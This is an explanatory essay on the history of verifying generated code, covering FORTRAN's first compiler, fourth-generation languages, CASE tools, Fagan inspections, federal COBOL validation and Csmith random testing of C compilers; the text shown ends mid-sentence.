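# What compilers, fourth-generation languages and CASE tools did to the burden of verifying code

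## Code generators and the work of checking them

A code generator is a program that writes code from a higher-level description, such as a formula, a request for a report, a diagram or a paragraph of English. Programmers have used such tools since the 1950s, and each new kind took over some of the work they used to do by hand. Compilers came first, then fourth-generation languages and computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools. AI models that write code from ordinary requests are the latest kind. All of these tools raise the practical question of who checks whether the generated code is correct.

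Verification means finding out whether a program does what it is supposed to do. People can do this by reading, testing or proof. Review is the part of verification in which a person reads code or a design to look for errors.

### Three waves of tools

A compiler translates source code, the text that people write, read and maintain, into object code, the machine instructions that the computer executes. IBM's FORTRAN, completed in 1957 for the company's 704 computer, was not the first compiler, but it was the one that won over sceptical programmers. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, began their examples with a root of a quadratic equation, which takes a single statement:

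`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

One asterisk means multiplication, two mean raising to a power, and SQRTF means square root. The compiler translated this line into a series of instructions for the 704. It had the machine calculate B/2 once instead of twice, and square it by multiplication because the general routine for powers was slower. The programmer did not have to write these instructions or know about them.

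A fourth-generation language (4GL) is a language for a narrow purpose, mostly databases and reports, in which users state what they want more than how to compute it. These products spread in the late 1970s and the 1980s. The label was always loose. Fisher (1986), in *A Functional Model for Fourth Generation Languages*, a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, found that experts could not even agree whether machine code counted as the first generation. The same bureau published a small example in Gray (1986), in *Guide to the Selection and Use of Fourth Generation Languages*. It is a request, in an invented 4GL, for the names and addresses of certain customers. One line names the customer file, one line lists the items to print, and the line between them picks the customers:

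`FIND ZIP-CODE > 02134 AND < 02500`

Gray's version of the same job in BASIC, an older general-purpose language, takes 19 lines. Most of them open and close the file, loop through the records and handle errors such as a file that will not open.

A CASE tool is software for drawing up designs, and some CASE products also generate code from them. Texas Instruments released one of these, the Information Engineering Facility (IEF), in 1987. An analyst using such a tool to design an order system might draw a box for customers and a box for orders, and join them with a line meaning that one customer can have many orders. The analyst then writes an action diagram, a structured outline of steps: look up the customer; if the unpaid balance exceeds the credit limit, refuse the order; otherwise record it. The tool turns these into a database definition and a program in COBOL, the usual language of business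 computing. An ordinary compiler then turns the COBOL into object code.

Generated code can be object code or text in a language such as COBOL or C. Some 4GLs, as Fisher notes, produced COBOL or a similar language, which a compiler then turned into object code, so a user's request went through two generators before anything ran.

### Where errors enter and what people can check

Errors can enter at three points. The description may be wrong, the generator may translate a correct description wrongly, or the fault may lie in the surrounding system (the stored data, the operating system, the library routines, or the other programs that supply the input).

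Gray's request shows how hard it can be to tell whether a description is right. It selects ZIP codes above 02134, so the list leaves out customers who live in 02134 itself. The user may have wanted that, or may have meant "from 02134 upwards" and chosen the wrong symbol. The BASIC version contains the same condition, so comparing the two programs does not help, and only someone who knows what the list is for can tell which the user meant.

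Checking the description does not reveal errors in the generator, because the description itself is correct. In a wrong-code bug, for example, a compiler silently produces object code with a different meaning from the source. 4GL products had faults too. Gray warned buyers that vendors often released new software with a fair number of bugs and corrected many of them only by the second or third release.

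People can look for these errors by checking the description, the generated code, the generator or the running system. These checks do not all catch the same errors.

| What people check | Error in the description | Error in the generator | Error in the surrounding system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description | Yes, if the reader knows the purpose | No | No |
| The generated code | Sometimes, but in a much longer text | Yes | Rarely |
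| The generator | No | Yes, and for all its users at once | No |
| The running system | Yes, if someone knows the right answer | Yes, for the inputs they try | Yes, for the inputs they try |

Backus (1981) recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that the FORTRAN group, in its 1954 report, advised users to check their description of a problem by working backwards from their formulas and reconstructing the problem independently. Checking the generator itself takes more effort, but one good set of tests for a compiler serves everyone who uses it. Tool qualification builds on this by having an authority approve a tool based on evidence about it, after which its users may skip some checks of its output.

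Tests of the running system can find the widest range of faults, because they can also expose faults in the surrounding system that a reader of the generated code would rarely notice. But they cover only the cases that somebody thought to try.

CASE vendors blurred these lines, sometimes usefully. Tech Monitor, a trade news outlet, reported that release 3.2 of the IEF let programmers debug at the level of the diagram. As the generated program ran, the action diagram moved along with it on the screen, so a programmer could watch the effect of each step without opening the COBOL. The programmer was testing the running system but following the test in the diagram. An earlier Tech Monitor item, on the product's British launch, said the code generator would produce "automatically debugged" COBOL. At most this can mean that the generator adds no errors of its own. If the analyst draws the credit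 check the wrong way round, even correctly translated COBOL will refuse orders from every customer who pays on time.

### Shrink, shift or disappear

When a generator takes over writing code, the work of checking it can shrink because less is needed, move to another person or tool, or go undone even though it is still needed.

Review hours are a poor measure of whether a code generator reduced the need for checking. A department that stops reading its generated COBOL records fewer hours whether the reading had become pointless or the staff had merely given it up. It is better to take one particular error and ask who would have found it before the tool arrived, and who would find it now.

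In the customer list example, a BASIC programmer can forget the line that closes the file, and then the programmer or a tester has to find the omission. The 4GL program has no such line, so there is less to check. But if the 4GL product itself mishandles the closing of files, the vendor's testers have to catch the fault, or failing them, the first customers. Checking that every BASIC programmer used to do separately has shifted to the vendor. It probably also takes less work overall, since one correction serves every buyer, but only if the vendor does the testing.

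The missing 02134 customers are the worrying case. In the older arrangement that Gray describes, computer professionals wrote the programs and users reviewed written specifications. With 4GLs, users in some organisations began building small applications themselves. A professional might have asked whether to include 02134, but a user working alone has nobody to raise the question. A printout of several hundred names does not show who is missing, so the omission will go unnoticed unless somebody compares the list with the file.

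Sometimes the same person still has to find the error, but with less work. Backus and colleagues describe a job that a programmer wrote in 47 FORTRAN statements, which the compiler expanded into about 1,000 instructions. The results were wrong. The programmer studied them and traced the fault to one of his own statements, without following the program step by step or printing out the contents of memory. The checking work shrank because he had 47 statements to search instead of about 1,000 instructions. But this is a single job selected by the compiler's makers, who admit that this makes it a poor measure of the system's usefulness.

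The test is weakest in its comparison with earlier practice, because plenty of hand-written code never had a second reader. If nobody would have caught a given error under the old arrangement, the new tool did not remove a check, however bad the result.

Responsibility for the result and the work of checking it can move separately. A company that buys a compiler leaves its maker to check the translation, but if a wrong-code bug garbles the payroll, the staff will still complain to the company. An accountant who builds a report in a 4GL takes over responsibility for its figures from the data processing department, without automatically taking on the department's testing routines.

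### Counting errors

Comparisons between tools often use defect density, the number of errors found in a program divided by its size. The two common measures of size can produce opposite results.

One is lines of code. Suppose the ZIP code condition in Gray's program is wrong and is the only error in either version. The 4GL version then has one error in 3 lines, or 333 per thousand lines, and the BASIC version has one in 19, or about 53 per thousand. By this measure the 4GL version is six times worse, although the same customers are missing from both lists. Even if the BASIC version had three errors, its rate would still be lower, at 158 per thousand.

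The alternative is to measure errors per function point, a unit of what a system does for its users, which analysts count independently of the programming language. Both versions of the customer list do the same thing, so they have the same number of function points. If each version has one error, their error densities are equal, and if the BASIC version has three errors to the other's one, its density is three times as high. This measure is closer to what a user would care about.

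Lines of code are also a problematic measure when a tool writes the code, because someone has to decide which lines to count. The one mistake in the 47-statement FORTRAN job amounts to about 21 errors per thousand source statements, or 1 per thousand machine instructions. Counting generated lines makes the tool that produces the most text look best. Fisher similarly doubted that source code was a good measure of productivity, since a programmer can write a great deal of code that is very hard for someone else to maintain.

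The numerator of defect density counts only the errors that people found, so a team that stops looking for errors will report a low density with either denominator.

### What a tool can and cannot take over

The classic argument about how far even a perfect generator could reduce checking comes from the computer scientist Frederick Brooks. His *No Silver Bullet* (1986) divides the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties, such as putting a design into a programming language and fitting it to a machine, come with current ways of producing software but are not part of its nature. The essential difficulty is working out the design itself: what data there are, how they relate, and what should happen in each case. For Brooks, the hard thing about building software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

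Brooks considered testing whether the code faithfully represents the design to be accidental work, which a tool can take over, but judged testing whether the design is any good to be essential work. Mathematical proof has a similar limit. Even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and Brooks thought that arriving at a complete and consistent specification was the hardest part of the whole task. In the customer list example, a flawless 4GL removes every worry about loops and file handling but does not answer the question about 02134.

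Brooks's title rests on simple arithmetic. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, a tool that eliminates it makes the whole job 1/(1 − *a*) times faster. The gain is twofold if *a* is one half, and a tenfold gain requires *a* to be nine tenths. Brooks thought the share was well below that by 1986, because high-level languages had already removed the largest part of the accidental work. He wrote that most observers credited those languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity and with better reliability.

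People had talked for almost 40 years of "automatic programming", in which a tool would write the program from a statement of the problem. Brooks quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who called the term "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was presently available". Backus's memory of 1954 supports Parnas, since many programmers then took automatic programming to mean little more than writing short names in place of numeric codes and addresses. Parnas also argued that in most cases people still have to specify the method of solution and not just the problem. If so, the description that goes into a generator is itself a program and needs checking like any other. 4GLs did not really escape this. Fisher pointed out that no 4GL on the market was "nonprocedural", if the word means that the order of the steps makes no difference.

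Brooks allowed for exceptions such as generators for sorting programs and some for differential equations, which started from a statement of the problem. In those fields a few parameters describe the problem, many methods of solution are known, and there are explicit rules for choosing among them. He could not see how this approach would carry over to ordinary software.

He gives no figures for how much of the effort goes into the essential part, and says only that he believes most of it does. The line between the two parts is also less firm than it looks. In Gray's BASIC program, somebody had to decide what happens when the customer file will not open (the program prints a message and stops). In the 4GL version, the vendor has already decided that. For a mailing list the choice is minor, and nobody will miss making it. In a hospital's drug records, what the system does when a file is missing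 may matter more than anything else in the design, and a user who never had to consider it has no reason to check what the vendor chose.

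## What programmers did with compiler output, 1954 to 1976

Before FORTRAN, nearly all programmers wrote a machine's instructions themselves, either as numbers or in assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. When a result looked wrong, they had no other program text to search. Backus recalls that in 1954 debugging took between a quarter and a half of a computer's time, and that a computing centre usually paid at least as much for its programmers as for the machine. If the two cost the same, programming and debugging made up between five eighths and three quarters of the total cost. A history on IBM's website says programmers spent "up to half" of their own time debugging, but Backus was writing about machine time.

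Easier debugging was therefore a selling point for any programming tool, and MIT's *Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), a set of summer course notes, already listed it among the aims of automatic coding. The FORTRAN group went further, predicting in its November 1954 report that the system would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". It so planned very little help with errors. The report made no special provision for locating mistakes in formulas, and suggested that somebody could write an error-finding program once people had some experience of the errors. Backus later called the group "hopelessly optimistic".

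Programmers still had to debug, and a fault could now lie either in their formulas or in the instructions the compiler had made from them. Some careful programmers kept reading the instructions to check the compiler, at least for a while. How long this made sense depended on what they distrusted.

### What the sceptics doubted

In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered a 704. The audiences were mostly sceptical, and they doubted above all that a compiler could produce fast programs. They had good reason, since earlier automatic programming systems had slowed their machines by a factor of five or ten. The FORTRAN group shared this worry and thought customers might well reject the system if compiled programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. It therefore treated designing an efficient translator as its main task and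 designing the language as a minor one.

Doubts about the speed of compiled code are fairly easy to settle. The programmer can time a few compiled programs, or read a few listings and compare them with what a good colleague would have written. A compiler that handles one ordinary loop well will probably handle the next one well, so there is little reason to keep checking after some sampling.

Doubts about correctness are different, because a compiler can translate fifty programs correctly and mistranslate the next one if it combines two features in a way nobody had tried. Anyone who reads object code to catch such errors has to read it for every program, and again after every change. If early users read object code mainly to judge speed, it is unsurprising that they stopped, and we can infer little from that about whether the translations were correct.

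Most of the early evidence suggests that programmers read compiler output to check its speed. In *FORTRAN*, their 1964 retrospective, Backus and Heising describe a design decision that made even this kind of reading less necessary. The compiler could not handle every loop efficiently, and the group wanted users to know in advance which loops it would. The group chose those written with the DO statement, which repeats a block of statements for successive values of a counter. Inside a DO loop, the compiler would generally use its fast method of finding items in a table, and elsewhere it would use a slower one. A programmer who knew this rule could judge a loop's speed from the source code.

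Some programmers who did read compiled code were unimpressed. *Questions and Discussion* (1960), the record of a session at a Los Angeles symposium on machine translation, includes a story from a participant named Mersel. Some of his organisation's better programmers ran a FORTRAN program, took out the compiled code and read it. They had heard that such code was 90 percent as good as an average programmer's. If so, they said, "then the average programmer should be fired". They were criticising the code's quality, and nobody in the story suggests that it gave wrong answers.

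### Output that looked wrong

Programmers who wanted to read the compiled program had to set a switch on the 704's console, according to the compiler's *Preliminary Operator's Manual* (IBM, 1957). The compiler always wrote out the source program and a map of where the object program would keep its data, but it added the object program in symbolic assembly language only if switch 2 was down. Switch 3 sent all of this to the printer.

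The listing could be baffling. Suppose a program works along a row of a table of numbers stored column by column, with 20 numbers to a column. The source refers to each item as A(I,J), meaning row I of column J. The obvious way to find the item is to multiply the column number by 20 and add the row number, every time round the loop. But adjacent items in a row are always 20 places apart in storage, so a good programmer would add 20 to the previous address instead. The compiler did this too where a DO statement controlled the counter, so someone checking the listing against the source would look for a multiplication and not find one.

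According to Backus, the compiler produced code that "would startle the programmers who studied it". The listings contained jumps that matched no statement in the source, and the compiler rearranged formulas radically. The same DO statement might produce no instructions in one program and many, scattered over several places, in another.

Programmers who read the compiler's output were sometimes so surprised that they suspected an error. In a 1978 conference talk, published as *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus said his own group would decide that the compiler had made a mistake, study the code carefully, and finally realise that it was correct. Frances Allen, an IBM compiler specialist, wrote in 1982 that some of the code was "so good that users thought it was wrong", as quoted by McJones in *History of FORTRAN and FORTRAN II*, an online archive. George Ryckman, a user who supervised computer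 operations at the General Motors Research Laboratories, spoke at the same 1978 conference. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, he recalled that it was "great sport" to scan the object program and either "marvel at the Translator or question its ...".

Concerns about speed and correctness were therefore not entirely separate, since people who opened a listing to see how efficient it was could end up doubting that it was correct. The stories also show that reading the output was a poor way to check it. The better the compiler optimised, the less its output resembled the source, and the more false alarms a reader would raise. Even the compiler's developers had to study a piece of correct code carefully before they could confirm that it was correct. A programmer at a customer's site, who did not know the translation methods, would have needed longer.

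### Who found the compiler's real errors

Some of the alarms were justified. Ryckman mentions "many translation errors" at General Motors, without saying how his staff found them. After IBM distributed the compiler in April 1957, the group that wrote it worked until late summer to track down bugs that customers had run into. Hal Stern, a member of the group, collected telegrams, letters and telephone calls from all over the country and passed each problem to whoever had written that part of the compiler. He then sent punched correction cards to every installation.

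Much of the checking had thus shifted to IBM, with the first customers as unpaid testers. IBM also gave each installation a complete listing of the compiler, four or five inches thick and known as the "Tome", so a customer could in principle have checked the compiler itself. Backus does not report that anyone used the Tome this way, and a program of about 25,000 instructions would have deterred most people.

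Hardware faults made checking harder, because reading the object code did not help when the machine carried out correct instructions wrongly. A large share of the error stops in IBM's operator's manual concern faulty tapes and drums, and the usual advice is to press the start button and try again. At Lockheed Aircraft in Georgia, according to McJones, a machine fault made the compiler behave differently from one run to the next, and an IBM engineer traced it using a microfilm listing of the compiler.

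Most users probably first judged the compiler by its results, as the staff of Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory did. In April 1957 they received an unlabelled box of about 2,000 cards, guessed that it was FORTRAN and fed it a test program. They got back a message that a particular statement was missing a comma. They corrected it and ran the program, which produced 28 pages of results, all correct except for some layout errors. In Backus's account, nobody looked at the compiled instructions. He added that it was probably their last trouble-free run for a long time.

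Large programs exposed more compiler faults than small ones. In a memoir that McJones quotes, Norm Hardy, who worked at the Livermore laboratory, recalls that his colleagues could not compile their large production program until IBM sent a newer, more reliable version of the compiler, a year or more after the first.

### Debugging in the source

IBM taught its customers to look for errors in the source. The debugging lesson in IBM's *Fortran Programmer's Primer*, an introductory manual of 1957, works through a small program that reads ten sets of three numbers, a, b and c, and adds up three sums. The programmer puts in an extra PRINT statement, which a console switch turns on, so that the machine prints the sums after each step. Then the programmer works out the first step by hand and compares:

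| | Machine | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sum 1 | 42.72019 | 42.72019 |
| Sum 2 | −15.52412 | −15.52412 |
| Sum 3 | −30.75996 | −779.36577 |

Only the third sum disagrees, so the fault should lie in the statement that computes it:

`SUM3 = SUM3 + A(I)*B(I) - C(I)`

The formula called for the square of c, but the programmer had left out the squaring. After correcting this, the programmer recompiles the program and repeats the test, and all three sums agree. Nobody examines the object program at any point in the lesson.

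The hand calculation starts from the original formula, not from the program, so it would also have exposed a compiler error. If the third sum had been wrong and the statement right, the programmer would have had a strong reason to ask for the symbolic listing and would have known which few lines to read. That is a sensible way to use object code, but it depends on somebody doing the arithmetic, and for most programs nobody could do more than a few steps.

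The compiler itself caught another class of mistake, errors of form. The first version checked most statements for these, printed a comment on each one it found, and went on to the next statement, but it would not finish translating a program that contained one. Some comments were clear, such as one pointing to a missing comma, but a missing parenthesis might be reported as a "nonzero level reduction", which Ryckman says beginners could never understand. Better diagnostics were one of the two main aims of FORTRAN II, which IBM released in 1958.

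The greater obstacle was compile time. Backus and Heising report that the 704 took about a minute to translate a program containing only the statement STOP, and after that produced about 100 instructions a minute. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) gives an average of seven machine instructions per FORTRAN statement. At those rates, a program of 300 statements would become 2,100 instructions and take about 22 minutes to compile. In the first version of FORTRAN, correcting one statement meant recompiling the whole program. These figures are consistent with Ryckman's recollection that compiling, testing and recompiling became too expensive above 300 to 400 statements.

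These delays gave programmers a reason to change the object code directly. Such a change, called a patch, takes effect without another long compilation. The compiler made this fairly convenient, since it could put out the program on tape in a symbolic form that, as Backus noted, was suitable for alteration and later assembly. But after a patch, the source no longer describes the program that runs, so anyone who later checks the source is checking the wrong text. The programmer Chuck Guzis (2015), in *Patching vs. new code* on a mailing list for old computers, recalled COBOL programs in regular use on an IBM 7080 with patches in assembly-language object code, and added that "nobody knew exactly what the patches did". This is one man's memory of one site, and it doesn't show how common the practice was.

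FORTRAN II gave programmers less reason to patch because it let them compile parts of a program separately. After a correction, they had to recompile only the part they had changed. At General Motors, at least, this was the main reason source-level debugging became practical for large programs, and programmers there then used FORTRAN for virtually all application programming.

Mersel complained in 1960 that debugging was harder in a non-machine language, because a programmer working in machine language could at least find out why a program had failed. Another speaker at the session, A. F. R. Brown, had addressed this problem in his own system for linguists. When an operator set a switch, the system recorded each command on tape before carrying it out, along with the most important current values. If a translation came out badly, the linguist could print the tape and follow the program step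 by step in the same terms used to write it.

Memory dumps lasted much longer than regular reading of object code. A dump is a printout of what the computer's memory contains when a program fails. MIT (1957), in a coding manual for its 704, described a "post-mortem" program that its staff had written for distribution to other users of the machine. Programmers used that name for routines that produced dumps. Nine years later, IBM's *Model 44 Programming System Guide to System Use for FORTRAN Programmers* (1966) still had a section of sample storage printouts, along with sections on source listings, storage maps and error messages. A programmer with a dump and a storage map could look up the value of a variable without understanding the instructions around it.

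The object listing also survived, and IBM's *OS FORTRAN IV G Compiler Program Logic Manual* (1968) includes it among the compiler's outputs. By 1970, IBM's *OS/360 FORTRAN IV G and H Programmer's Guide* explained the error messages that programmers might see during execution as well as compilation. Programmers could still read object code, but they needed to less and less.

### Why reading became rare

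Backus and Heising gave the most direct account of how programmers stopped reading compiler output. They wrote that the computing community "inspected the object programs, found them acceptable", and slowly used the system more and more. By this account, programmers read the output for a trial period. That makes sense if they doubted the speed of the compiled code, since a fair sample can settle that question for good. It is a much weaker explanation of why they would stop checking for correctness, because customers were still reporting many errors after delivery.

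People probably adopted FORTRAN more because it saved money than because they had inspected the compiled code. When asked in 1978 why a sceptical public had taken it up so quickly, Backus said there were many reasons but "mainly it was economics", according to *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*. The Service Bureau Corporation, a contract programming firm that kept careful records, found that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much in FORTRAN as in symbolic machine language. At General Motors, FORTRAN cut the work of programming and coding by a factor of 5 to 10, and the total cost of a typical job, including machine time and debugging, by a factor of 2.5. A firm would have lost much of this saving if its programmers had read every compiled instruction.

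The people writing programs also changed. General Motors had 15 to 20 full-time programmers before FORTRAN, and it ran training classes so that engineers and scientists could write their own programs. Within eight months, FORTRAN accounted for 40 percent of the load on its 704. Many of the newcomers had presumably never learned the machine's instructions, so they had no habit of reading object code to give up. By the autumn of 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for some 66 machines of this type. The amount of object code was growing quickly, while the share of programmers who could read it was almost certainly shrinking.

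The evidence for all of this is thin. Backus led the group that built the compiler, and Heising also worked for IBM. Ryckman was a customer, but he had suggested features for the language and his laboratory had invested in it early. Mersel was a sceptic, but he left only an anecdote. Several of these accounts also date from twenty years after the events. None of these people counted how often programmers asked for the symbolic listing, although a switch on the console controlled it and an operator could have kept a tally. It seems safe to conclude that many early users looked at compiled code and that routine use did not require it. It is not known when the typical programmer stopped looking, or how many compiler errors went unnoticed as a result.

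### COBOL and the manager as reader

COBOL, which a committee of computer manufacturers and US government users began to design in 1959, raised hopes of a new kind of reader. Its statements resemble English sentences. A payroll program might contain the line

`MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING GROSS-PAY`

where FORTRAN would have `PAY = HOURS*RATE`. Supporters of the language promised that managers would be able to read programs written this way, and not only the specialists who wrote them.

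If managers had done so, checking would have improved. A payroll manager knows that overtime earns a higher rate, and might notice that this line pays every hour at the same rate. A programmer who knew only the language would have no reason to object. But the English wording helps with single statements much more than with whole programs. To find out whether RATE already allows for overtime, the manager would have to find every other place in the program that sets it, which is a programmer's job in any language.

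Early opinion of COBOL was divided for other reasons, and none of the speakers at the 1960 symposium mentioned managers. One speaker, Blickstein, said that almost every attempt at a general language for business had failed, because each one shut its users out of something they needed. He wished COBOL luck but was "frankly not very hopeful". COBOL succeeded despite his doubts, but its success isn't evidence that managers read the programs, because programmers had plenty of reasons of their own to use it.

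### Fagan's inspections

Organised reading of programs by people other than their authors became established in the 1970s. Michael Fagan of IBM set out its best-known form in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976), a procedure for a team of about four, consisting of a moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who coded it, and a tester. The team inspected the detailed design before anyone wrote code from it, then inspected the source code after it had compiled without error messages and before the programmer began to test it.

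The members first studied the document on their own. Then they met, and one of them talked the others through the logic, covering every branch at least once. Their task was to find errors, not to discuss how to correct them. Fagan recommended a slow pace. For designs, this was about 100 statements an hour in preparation and 130 in the meeting, and for code it was 125 and 150. Comments did not count as statements.

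Inspecting a thousand statements of code would take each member of a four-person team 8 hours of preparation and a little under 7 hours of meetings, or about 59 hours for the whole team, before anyone corrected an error. In one trial, on a COBOL program of some 4,400 statements at the insurance company Aetna, inspections found 82 percent of the errors detected during development, and testing found the rest.

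That is an impressive result for a method that does not run the program, but it comes from the method's inventor and from one modest program. The figure also includes only known errors, so the share of all errors was lower by an unknown amount.

The compiler had already produced object code by the time of the code inspection, yet the team read the source, which shows how far practice had moved since 1957. Reading the object code as well would have taken much longer. If each statement became seven instructions, as in FORTRAN on the 704, the thousand statements would become 7,000 instructions, and at the same pace the team would need about 410 hours to read them, compared with 59 for the source. The true figure would probably be higher, since optimised instructions are harder to follow than source code. Some safety-critical projects continued to check code at that level. In ordinary business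 programming, such as the Aetna program, the four inspectors could not have seen a compiler error, and finding it would have been left to the program's own tests or to official tests of the compiler.

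## Errors found in compilers by official test suites and random testing

Programmers who do not read object code depend on others to test the compiler. The US armed forces took on part of this work for COBOL in the late 1960s. Information Management, Inc., a San Francisco firm, built a testing system for the Air Force between August 1967 and January 1969. The Air Force wanted to know how closely each manufacturer's compiler followed the new COBOL standard. The Electronic Systems Division's *User's Manual COBOL Compiler Validation System* (1970) describes how the system worked.

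Each test was a short piece of COBOL that set up some data, ran one kind of statement and compared the result with the answer the standard required. A test of MULTIPLY, for instance, might multiply 40 by 2.50 and compare the result with 100.00. If the two differed, the program printed a clearly marked failure, so nobody had to read object code.

Many COBOL statements come in several forms and accept several types of data. Trying every combination would have taken an enormous number of tests, so the suite covered only a sample chosen by judgement. It also left out incorrect programs, manufacturers' additions to the language, and the speed of the compiled code. A compiler could therefore pass even if it accepted incorrect programs without reporting an error.

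By the late 1970s the Department of the Navy housed the Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service, which tested compilers against the standard that federal agencies had to follow when buying them. The service also tested FORTRAN compilers, and the Department of Defense later set up a suite for Ada, a language it had commissioned. The suite for the 1985 version of COBOL had about 300 programs, each containing several tests, according to the National Computing Centre's *COBOL 85 Compiler Validation System (CCVS 85) User Guide (Version 2.0)* (1986).

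### One validation in 1978

The Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service's *Validation Summary Report* (April 1978) covers release 2.1 of IBM's OS/VS COBOL, running on a System/370 Model 168, and gives the outcome of each group of test programs. The testers compiled and ran the programs for most parts of the language. When the compiler rejected a statement or a program stopped abnormally, they deleted that test and ran the rest again. They ran the suite with and without the compiler's optimiser and found no difference.

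Only one kind of statement gave a wrong result. The test moved a piece of text into a numeric field with two digits before the decimal point and three after it:

`MOVE ALL 'ABC123' TO MOVE5`

The testers expected the field to hold 23.000 afterwards, but it held 00.000. A similar test gave 0.00 where they expected 2.00. In both cases the compiler had warned that text should not go into a numeric field and that it was substituting zero. Few business programs would move letters into a number.

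The testers listed 31 other discrepancies, all concerning warnings that the compiler should have given or withheld. The federal standard divided COBOL into four levels so that smaller machines could have smaller compilers. A compiler had to mark any statement that went beyond the level the programmer chose. IBM's compiler failed to mark many of the statements that handle certain kinds of files, and marked a few it should not have. An agency that wrote programs on a large machine for use on small ones could not rely on these marks, and might discover that a program went beyond the chosen level only when a small machine's compiler rejected it.

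The gaps in the testing mattered at least as much. The service did not test the part of COBOL that handles communication with terminals, because its rules were still in dispute and the testing facilities were inadequate. It had also taken out all COMPUTE statements, which evaluate formulas. The standard let each manufacturer decide how many digits to keep in the middle of a calculation, so the testers could not predict a single right answer. A payroll programmer could write

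`MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING GROSS-PAY`

and use a statement the service had tested, or write

`COMPUTE GROSS-PAY = HOURS * RATE + BONUS`

and use one it had not.

The report showed buyers that this release followed the standard on nearly everything tested, but that one odd statement gave zeros and the level markings were unreliable. The service warned that its results applied only to this version of the compiler on this computer and operating system, and that manufacturers changed their products several times a year.

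The service had found even less wrong with IBM's FORTRAN IV H Extended a few months earlier. According to the Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service's *FORTRAN Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1977), no test that compiled gave a wrong result. The compiler rejected one valid construct, a function that ignores its input, such as one that returns 32767 whatever number it receives. The programmer finds out immediately and can write the function another way.

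### How much a pass was worth

A compiler could pass most of a public test suite and still fail many similar tests from elsewhere. Seyfer's *Tailoring Testing to a Specific Compiler* (1982) reports this result for a Pascal compiler that his employer, Sperry Univac, was developing. At an early stage the developers relied almost entirely on a respected public suite of 318 tests. Leaving aside features not yet built, the compiler passed 206 of the suite's 227 tests of conformity to the standard (90.7 percent). It passed only 45 of 98 similar tests from other sources (45.9 percent). Seyfer did not think a few bugs could explain so many failures, and concluded that the compiler had become tuned to the suite.

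This product was unfinished, and the gap was probably smaller for compilers on sale. But any manufacturer could tune a compiler in the same way, because the government sold its COBOL tests on magnetic tape. A developer could run them, correct whatever failed, and leave similar faults elsewhere.

The tests were also mostly short. Seyfer recommended this because a short test locates a fault more precisely, and he found that only 1 to 5 percent of tests needed to exceed about 50 lines. But short tests rarely combine many features of the language, as he acknowledged, and some compiler errors appear only in programs that do.

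A government agency could buy a certified compiler that no official had tested. The General Services Administration's *Certificate of Validation* (1986) for a Cray supercomputer compiler, dated 7 October, also covered any later release that Cray brought out before the certificate expired on 1 November 1987. The printed form refers to COBOL, although the compiler it names, CFT, was Cray's FORTRAN compiler. Renewal at least gave vendors a reason to correct known faults, since the certificate stated that no errors from a previous validation remained.

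The US compiler validation service closed in 1998. *Compiler validation used to be a big thing*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, reports that the list of validated products from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran to nearly 150 pages at its height. Vendors paid for the tests, and so many computer manufacturers went out of business during the 1990s that too few customers remained to support the service. The post argues that validation was needed only because so many vendors had implemented the standards differently, and that having fewer vendors solved this problem more effectively than validation did.

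That is a good argument about moving programs between machines, but it does not apply to wrong-code bugs. If everyone uses the same compiler, their results will match even when the compiler is wrong. We also cannot infer from the closure whether compilers had become more reliable, because the service ended for lack of money.

### Comparing compilers on random programs

A fixed suite contains the same programs every time, so researchers also tried generating new ones at random. The difficulty is to know what a random program ought to print. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, got round this by comparing compilers with each other. Their tool, Csmith, writes random programs in C, a language that programmers use for operating systems and much other basic software. One test goes like this:

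1. Csmith builds a program piece by piece, choosing at random among loops, assignments, function calls and so on. It throws away any piece that would break its safety rules.
2. It adds instructions at the end that combine the values of the program's main variables into a single number, a checksum, and print it.
3. A second program compiles the result with several compilers and runs each version.
4. If two versions print 4471 and the third prints 4470, the third compiler is the suspect.

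The vote would fail if most of the compilers made the same mistake. The team checked suspicious cases by hand and never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

The safety rules exist because a C program does not always have one correct result. The C standard of 1999 lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, where a compiler may do anything at all, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where it may choose among several options. Take the test

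`x + 1 > x`

when x already holds the largest number that fits. One compiler may assume that x + 1 is always greater than x, and answer yes. Another may do the addition, which wraps around to a large negative number, and answer no. Both obey the standard, so the disagreement would be a false alarm.

Csmith avoids this by replacing risky additions with calls to a function that checks whether the sum will fit before adding. It also keeps table positions within the table's bounds. C does not fix whether a variable is read before or after a function is called in the same expression, so if an expression uses a variable p and calls a function that might change p, Csmith discards the call and tries something else. About a tenth of the programs appear to run for ever, and the testers stop them after a few seconds.

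### What Csmith found

Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. This included commercial products, where both kinds of error turned up within hours. Most of the work went into two free compilers, GCC and LLVM:

| | Crashes of the compiler | Wrong code | Total |
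|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 50 | 29 | 79 |
| LLVM | 136 | 66 | 202 |

Two thirds of these bugs stopped the compiler, so a programmer would have noticed them. The other 95 were wrong-code bugs, and some affected very ordinary code. The version of GCC shipped with one release of the Ubuntu operating system miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. Ubuntu's own changes to GCC had introduced the fault.

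Many of the bugs arose when a compiler applied a valid shortcut in the wrong circumstances. Suppose a program asks whether x equals 2 or is less than 5. The first question is redundant, since 2 is less than 5, and the compiler can drop it. For the condition

`(x == 0) || (x < -3)`

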